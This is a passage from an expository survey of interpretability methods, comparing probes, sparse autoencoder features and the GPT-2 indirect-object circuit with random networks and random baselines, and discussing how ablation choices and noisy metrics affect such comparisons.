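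In the first experiment, they took 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged BERT's activations over the tokens of each sentence, and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell positive sentiment from negative. At every layer, the probe on the trained BERT beat random guessing by a large margin, but its performance was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the networks with redrawn weights, though the gap tended to widen in later layers. The random networks probably did well because each word still has its own embedding, even if the numbers in it are arbitrary. The average therefore reflects which words the sentence contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews.

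For parts of speech, they trained one probe per layer on 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text, and again compared BERT with fully randomised copies. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier work had found. Only these layers did significantly better than the random networks, and they beat them by much less than they beat always guessing the most common tag. A hundred random networks are too few for any result to pass a Bonferroni correction for BERT's twelve layers, so the differences are significant only if each layer counts as a separate test.

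The last experiment re-examined a well-known result from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of almost 40,000 places from the activations of Llama-2 models as they processed the places' names. The probes' R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that their predictions account for, reached 0.91 in the largest model. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that language models learn some of the basic ingredients of a world model.

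Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-160m, a much smaller model. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, perhaps because pieces of names such as "San" or "shire" are more common in some regions than in others. With random blocks, R² fell gradually to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks scored slightly higher than the random ones. By the final layers this small gap was about 25 standard deviations, because the scores of the random networks varied so little. The trained layers do add some information about location, but a comparison with random guessing would have attributed to them much that was already in the embeddings.

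Even if the layers add real information, it may be unclear what that information is. Gurnee and Tegmark considered whether Llama-2 might represent only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn to output a latitude of about 46 for "in France" and 36 for "in Japan", so the map would be in the probe and not in the model. They left out one country at a time when training the probe, then tested it on places there. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would score 0.5. Leaving out the country being tested raised the largest model's error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a real map, since features for regions that cross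 national borders could produce the same result.

### What a tie with a random network means

Comparing a trained layer with a random network measures only how much training added to a probe's score. A trained layer that does no better may still contain the property, because the random network's activations may contain it too. Méloux and colleagues make this point about their part-of-speech results. The outer layers of BERT do not lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the tokens themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

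Probes can also reach similar accuracy on two networks in different ways. The linear probe for parts of speech was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. This was harder to do from ELMo's second layer, so the probe there must have used something else that ELMo had learned. Zhang and Bowman similarly found that their trained and untrained networks were close together only when the probes had plenty of data. Networks that score the same with one probe size and amount of data may therefore score differently with another.

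### Encoded and used information

Even if a probe beats every control, the network may not use what the probe found. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on as many sentences of mixed tense. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started from random embeddings, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

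They also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, so it was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer neurons retained less of this irrelevant information.

Researchers can use ablation to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict a linguistic property from BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's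 final layer when the word was visible in the input. The intact model was right 94% of the time in this setting.

| Property removed | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
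| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find both basic parts of speech and phrase boundaries, but deleting part of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions, while deleting phrase boundaries did none. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from deletion. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and deleting 738 of them at random was nearly as harmful as deleting grammatical relations. When Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output layer, word prediction recovered for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so deleting those had also removed other information.

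The random directions match the real ones in number but not in how much the activations vary along them, so some of the extra damage may come from deleting directions with more variation. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find, and later layers can sometimes recover the property from what remains. A property that is unused at one layer may also matter at another. When BERT predicted hidden words, deleting information about phrase boundaries from its middle layers reduced its accuracy, though only slightly for the starts of phrases.

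## Sparse autoencoder features compared with random features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few features from a large set. Researchers find out afterwards what each feature responds to, whereas to train a probe they have to decide in advance what to look for.

SAEs rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many more features than it has activations. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions can overlap without much confusion because only a few features are present at a time. For a list of activations x, the SAE computes

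z = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

The function f sets most entries of z to zero. Researchers call each entry a latent. The matching column of W₂ is the direction that the latent adds to x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of x. In the original design, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The squared error term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the other term penalises active latents. Suppose an SAE has latents for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly from the first two, with latents of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a latent of 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single latent, so training favours the single latent. A popular newer design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

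### How language models label features and score the labels

An SAE can have more than 100,000 latents, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use a language model to label them. They collect the passages where a latent is most active and ask the model what the active tokens have in common. They then test the label on other passages. In *detection*, a language model is given the label and picks out the passages that activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes labelling software, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

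A high score shows that the label predicts when the latent is active. Under the favoured explanation, a well-labelled latent is also a unit of the network's computation, something the network learned to compute and uses in later layers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different random starting weights, and only 30% of the features were shared. This is a reason to doubt the favoured explanation, because the starting weights should matter much less if SAEs simply recovered the network's own units.

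### SAEs trained on random networks

If label scores measure learned computation, they should drop when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of language models whose starting weights are public. They trained TopK SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each.

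| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | Values before training | Values before training |
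| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen latents and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random networks did relatively worse on small models such as Pythia-70m. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text, or changing their size, changed the pattern little. On Pythia-1b, even an SAE with only four active latents got similar label scores, although its reconstructions were clearly worse.

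A small difference in scores between trained and random networks could go undetected in a sample of 100 latents. But the difference would have to be large for the score to be proof of learned computation.

### Why random networks have features that are easy to label

The latents that Heap and colleagues sampled from random networks suggest an explanation. One latent in a late layer was active on the word "tasks" in passages about both cryptocurrency and mitochondria. Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", although its label wrongly described nouns for people or things "possessing or having authority over something". As in the probing experiments, each token keeps its own embedding even in a random network. An SAE can find the pattern that this embedding produces in later layers, and "active on the word 'tasks'" is an easy label to write and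 check. In the noise control, "tasks" has a different vector every time, so it produces no such pattern.

Random layers may also preserve superposition. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz + ε, where z contains a few active features, the columns of D are their directions and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same few features still describe the result, but their directions are now WD. A real layer also contains non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in a toy example that superposition appeared to persist through those too.

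Random layers may create some of this structure. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network and found that SAEs could reconstruct the output with fewer active latents than the original noise. The same happened with trained GloVe word embeddings. Heap and colleagues did not determine how much of the result comes from structure in the text and how much from the random layers.

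### Measuring abstractness

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. If p(t) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its top passages, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A latent that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth.

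The noise control had consistently high entropy but its labels failed, so high entropy alone does not make a feature abstract. In random networks, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse label scores. Only the trained networks had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. This combination distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which the average label score does not do, but it misses some learned features. For example, a latent that is active on "bank" only when the passage is about rivers has an entropy of 0, although the network must have used the context to identify that meaning.

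### Replies from SAE researchers

The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and readers soon compared it to the dead salmon. In a forum thread on how seriously to take the comparison, SAE researcher Logan Riggs pointed out that Anthropic had already tried random weights in its first SAE paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Anthropic's researchers found many single-token features in a random one-layer model and could make little sense of the others. Riggs argued that single-token features are the easiest to label, which would explain the similar scores. He also said that no SAE would find in a random model a feature he described from a trained one, which tracked a token's position. The thread also quotes Leo Gao, another SAE researcher, who blamed "problems with SAE evaluation methodology" and expected features from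 random networks to be much worse in quality.

Heap and colleagues largely agree. They write that they do not claim SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and the paper's later title identifies the metrics as the problem. They also cite two cases where trained networks clearly did better. In Anthropic's one-layer model, label scores separated trained from random weights. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the data, unlike the meaning of an unusual word.

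Other researchers worried that SAE features might describe the data more than the network. *stefanhex's shortform* compares an SAE with K-means clustering, which replaces each activation vector with the nearest of a fixed set of typical vectors. Clustering explained 72–87% of the variance with the equivalent of one active latent, so an SAE's good reconstructions might come from clusters in the data rather than from superposition. To distinguish features of the network from features of the data, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes mixing five real SAE features with five made-up ones and checking whether someone can pick out the real ones without using the dataset. This should be possible if the network's weights are adapted to the real features.

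### SAEs with random parts

A researcher can also leave the network unchanged and randomise the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three baselines, each of which keeps part of the SAE at or near random values while the rest trains normally.

- The *frozen decoder* has fixed random directions in W₂. In the main experiments, the researchers drew them to match the covariance of real activations.
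- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- The *frozen encoder* has fixed random weights in W₁, so training can change only the threshold at which each latent becomes active and the direction it adds.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three runs for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, where 1 is perfect. The probing columns give the accuracy of a probe that uses only the latents most closely tied to a concept, such as a person's profession, where guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, they swapped latents between pairs such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's output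 for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

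Labels for the soft-frozen decoder's latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Some of the baselines' latents had quite abstract labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". This is consistent with the single-token features in random networks, because all the SAEs here take a trained network's activations as input.

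Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability, probing and causal editing. But their headline figures use the best baseline for each metric. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline does well on every metric. Across all the models and layers in their tables, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three runs each, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

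Latents in the soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal despite starting from random directions. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent may be useful without coming that close. Even when they raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, which still allows 0.31 with a direction at right angles, causal editing fell only to 0.681.

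The frozen decoder is a stricter control, and it did badly on causal editing. The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder scored 0.554, not far above that. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the similar scores there mainly show that none of them edited much.

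The frozen decoder came closest to the trained one in one-latent probing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of latents, since some of the 73,728 will follow almost any concept by chance. The salmon study had the same problem with its voxels, and in one-latent probing the researcher reports only the best match.

They also tested SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 features from a known list of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200 features while explaining 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. TopK did not show the same advantage on Gemma, where its random baselines again came close to the trained version.

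### How reliable the metrics are

A trained and a random SAE can also tie because the metric is too noisy or insensitive to separate them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured this for the metrics in SAEBench, a standard test suite for SAEs. Chanin scored one SAE at the same layer of Gemma five times with different random seeds. For one-latent probing, two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 for single runs to separate them reliably, but the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder differed by 0.029. For five latents, the threshold is 0.012, and the fully trained SAE beat every baseline by more than 0.05. With 113 datasets instead of five, one-latent probing could detect a difference of 0.004.

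Chanin then checked the metrics against artificial data with known features. Probing scores mostly rose with the true quality of the SAE, but they levelled off early. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another metric, spurious correlation removal, measures whether deleting latents removes a bias from a probe, such as a tendency to assume that doctors are male. On this metric, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents deleted, scores on Gemma fell as training went on. If a random baseline matched a trained SAE on this metric, the match would therefore not be evidence about the quality of either.

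### Null acceptance, positive acceptance and consequence agreement

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) separates two ways in which a test can mislead. It may accept candidates that are empty, or it may reject those and still accept candidates that do not have the role claimed for them. The paper calls the test that a researcher uses to accept a finding G, and an independent test of what the finding implies H. It then defines three rates:

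- The *null acceptance rate* is the share of null candidates that G accepts.
- The *positive acceptance rate* is the share of known genuine candidates that G accepts.
- The *consequence agreement rate* is the share of candidates accepted by G, leaving out the nulls, that H also supports.

An example from physics shows why the null acceptance rate matters. Physicists often look for a simpler description of a complicated system, and they commonly require that the future values of the simpler variables be predictable from those variables alone. A description that assigns zero to every state meets this requirement perfectly but contains no information. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and the five failures were numerical artifacts.

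A popular measure of similarity between networks has a related weakness. Suppose a researcher fits a linear map from the activations of one language model to those of another and claims that it matches corresponding directions. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores the similarity of the two sets of activations, X and Y, as

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

with one row per token and each column centred on its mean. The map does not appear in the formula. When the researchers rotated the map at random, its R² on new text fell from 0.82 to −0.96, but CKA stayed at 0.61. On four pairs of Pythia layers, a test that accepted a map if either R² or CKA exceeded 0.5 let through 12 of 20 nulls, a null acceptance rate of 0.60. The researchers then altered an activation in one model, carried the change over to the other with the map, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. This test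 accepted all four genuine maps and none of the nulls.

### Enriched features under ablation

For SAEs, the paper tested each latent by its *enrichment*, which is how often a certain token comes next when the latent is active divided by how often it comes next overall. If "York" is the next token 0.1% of the time overall and 5% of the time when the latent is active, the enrichment is 50. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and accepted any latent with an enrichment above 4. In each layer they also tested four nulls: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates shuffled, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a latent that was almost never active. All 16 nulls failed, so the null acceptance rate was zero. However, they were easy to reject, because none scored above 1.2, while the real features behind the noisy copies scored between 137 and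 187.

The researchers then took the 150 most enriched latents in each layer and subtracted each one's contribution from the network's activations. If a latent really serves to predict "York", removing it should hurt predictions of "York" more than other predictions. They calculated

S = (loss increase on the concept − loss increase elsewhere) / standard error

and counted a latent as supported if S exceeded 1.96 and predictions of the concept got worse. As matched controls, each latent had three others from the same layer with similar activity but a different top concept.

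Ablation showed a specific effect on the network's predictions for 45% of the 405 latents that could be tested this way, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points. Enrichment therefore picks out latents with a specific effect, which is better evidence for the favoured explanation than any label score. But many latents that pass the enrichment test show no such effect under ablation. The control rate is so low partly because at least two of a latent's three controls had to pass. With one control per latent, the rate was 2%, about what a threshold of 1.96 would produce if the controls had no specific effect.

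The ablation test could also have missed real effects. As a positive control, the researchers ablated the direction that most directly raises the network's score for each concept token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the enriched latents and none of the matched controls. In one layer of Pythia-410M, ablating the direction hurt other predictions more than the concept 93% of the time, so the positive control did not work in that layer. A different intervention, switching a latent on where it is normally silent, supported 65% of the 405 latents. At least one of the two interventions supported 70%, but the second had no matched controls.

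The researchers did not test another 191 latents because their concepts were too rare in the text set aside for ablation. For 118 of them, the concept was the token "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article and never in the ablation text. Counting the untested latents as failures would lower the 0.45 to 0.31. The researchers also changed several parts of the analysis after seeing initial results, including how they chose each latent's concept and its controls. The first version gave 0.46 for the enriched latents and 0.07 for the controls, so the large gap existed before the changes.

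## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 compared with random circuits

The language model GPT-2 small completes the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*.

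They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

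### What the heads do

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. They divided the heads into seven groups.

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
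| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repetition in a second way |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

The researchers found the groups of heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct path to the component they were studying, so that changes in other heads would not affect the result. They then tested the heads' roles separately. When they simulated a name mover attending only to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

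The proposed algorithm also makes a discriminating prediction. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates, but it doesn't show which heads do the detecting. (With flexible enough alignment maps, researchers have matched an algorithm for this task even to untrained models.)

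### The published circuit and a simpler one

To test how well the circuit works alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that a name should come next, but not which name. They left the MLPs intact. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, or 87% of the model's value.

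A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. By faithfulness alone, it would be the better explanation. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because the simpler one cannot reproduce how the model responds to ablation. When they ablated all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

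Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. If a researcher ablates the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, the two should still behave alike. The larger circuit met this criterion for random sets of heads and for whole groups, and the simpler one did not. But when they searched for the sets that would make the larger circuit and the model differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original behaviour. The simpler circuit did about as badly, so neither is a complete account of how the model performs the task.

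### Three ideal properties as statistical tests

The simpler circuit was a single alternative, chosen by hand. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed tests that apply to any circuit. Some of these tests compare the circuit with random ones. They define a circuit as a set of edges, which are the connections between heads, MLPs, input and output. To run a circuit alone, they usually replace the activation on every other edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with different names.

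The tests covered six published circuits. Two are in GPT-2 small: the IOI circuit and a Greater-Than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Two are in small trained transformers: an induction circuit and the Docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The last two are in transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from a known algorithm, without training. Their correct circuits are therefore known, so they can serve as positive controls.

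The first ideal property is *preservation*, which means that the circuit performs the task as well as the model. Let Δ be the circuit's score on an input minus the model's score. If the two perform equally well, the circuit should be ahead about half the time, so the null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < 0.1.

The test statistic is the distance between one half and the observed share of inputs on which the circuit is ahead.

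*Localisation* means everything relevant to the task is in the circuit. If so, the rest of the model should be useless for the task once the circuit is knocked out, and its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. Shi and colleagues measured dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear relationships. They shuffled the model's scores among the inputs many times and counted how often the shuffled scores showed more dependence than the real ones.

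A circuit is *minimal* if it contains no unnecessary edges. The effect of an edge is the average change in the circuit's score when that edge is removed. Shi and colleagues estimated this effect for useless edges by adding a random path to the circuit and removing one of the new edges, 10,000 times for each GPT-2 circuit. The null hypothesis is that the edge under test has a larger effect than at least 90% of these random edges. The circuit is not minimal if the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge after a Bonferroni correction.

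In all three tests, the null hypothesis describes the ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject that hypothesis. (The caption of the paper's results table reverses this.) A circuit can therefore pass more easily when there is little data. With ten inputs, a circuit that beat the model on two of them would get a p-value of about 0.18 in the preservation test and pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a flawed circuit would pass.

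| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Docstring result is unclear because the main text counts the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the random ones.

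The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit outscored the full model on 24% of inputs, the highest share of any trained circuit but well short of half. With the circuit knocked out, the model's scores still depended on the full model's scores (p = 0.01). Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges had little effect on its faithfulness, and the same was true of removing about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges.

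The preservation test ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's, so it would fail a circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every input but pass one that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest. A circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference was therefore likely to fail.

### Beating 90% of random circuits

Shi and colleagues also devised two less strict tests, which require the circuit to do better than random circuits. They built each random circuit by taking random walks through the network from input to output and adding the edges of each walk until the circuit reached the required size. Every edge therefore lies on a complete path. Edges picked one at a time might not connect to anything, and a circuit made of them would be too easy to beat.

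The *sufficiency* test compared the published circuit with 100 random circuits, counting a win for each one that was less faithful. The null hypothesis is that the published circuit beats fewer than 90% of all random circuits that could be drawn. At exactly 90%, the number of wins in 100 draws follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 90. The probability is then 0.058 for 95 or more wins and 0.024 for 96 or more, so a circuit needs at least 96 wins to pass at the 0.05 level.

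The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The Docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of their models' edges.

The second test, *partial necessity*, compares the damage from knocking out the published circuit with the damage from knocking out a random one of the same size. All four trained circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, and all except Docstring passed when the random circuits could include any edge in the model. However, for IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This is possible because damage is measured as the distance from the model's normal score. A model that receives only corrupted activations has no information favouring either name, so its logit difference should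 be near zero. A partly corrupted model may favour the wrong name and end up further from the normal score. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, and they concluded that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

Beating random circuits is a much weaker result than matching the model, because most random circuits perform very poorly. Suppose random circuits of a certain size have logit differences between 0 and 0.3. A circuit with a difference of 0.5 would beat them all while missing 86% of the model's 3.56. Making the random circuits larger raises the standard less than it may seem. If a task depends on 50 particular edges, a random circuit that includes each edge independently with 90% probability will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. That the IOI circuit beats very large random circuits is therefore good evidence that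 its particular edges matter, and it rules out the idea that any large part of the network would suffice. This result is compatible with the circuit's failure on all three ideal tests.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The 87% figure depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices researchers must make, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what to replace their activations with, and which tokens to ablate at. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

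When Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the IOI circuit, some scores fell below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name, and others rose above 100%. Ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating whole heads. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token instead of only those specified in the circuit's description. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular tokens but tested it by ablating whole heads. The test that best fits their description gave a median score well over 100%.

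The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower score for their circuit.

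Scores varied widely between individual prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues took this as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) consider the extreme scores mostly harmless, because the measure divides by the size of the model's own effect. If the model's effect on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, although neither shows much of a preference. However, Wu and colleagues also found that different sentence templates activated different circuits, in the IOI task and others, so a circuit found by averaging over many templates may be a blend of several.

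Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices have no right answer, because the ablation partly defines the task. In one example, a Tracr model reports, at each position in a string, what share of the letters so far are "x". One edge in this model carries only information about position. Replacing its activation with one from another string changes nothing, since the positions are the same in both, so the edge is not part of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero destroys the information, so the edge is then part of the circuit. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but only because the researchers had used one kind of ablation to find the circuits and the other to judge them. When both steps used the same kind, all three methods were perfect. For IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation must also work out that a name comes next,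 while mean ablation supplies that information.

A comparison with random circuits therefore holds only for the kind of ablation used, and changing the ablation can change which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, started from the published IOI circuit, which has 963 edges in their version, and made altered circuits of the same size by replacing between one edge and 75% of the edges with others. They counted a circuit as better than another if it gave the same answer as the full model on more new prompts. When they compared the published circuit with altered ones, the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs if they replaced activations with those from other prompts, 3.9% if they used zeros and 33.9% if they used averages, as Wang and colleagues had. This test favors replacement with activations from other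 prompts, because Geng and colleagues also used that ablation to decide which circuit was better.

The published circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99% of the new prompts. This is consistent with its failure in the preservation test, which compares scores. A circuit can give the highest score to the same name as the model almost every time, but by a smaller margin.

### 15,840 ways to find the circuit

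Researchers also have to make such choices when they search for a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that varying several settings at once produced many different IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices change the conclusions. The motivation was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. Such a document would be useful only if two competent analysts who examined the same model with the same software reached compatible conclusions.

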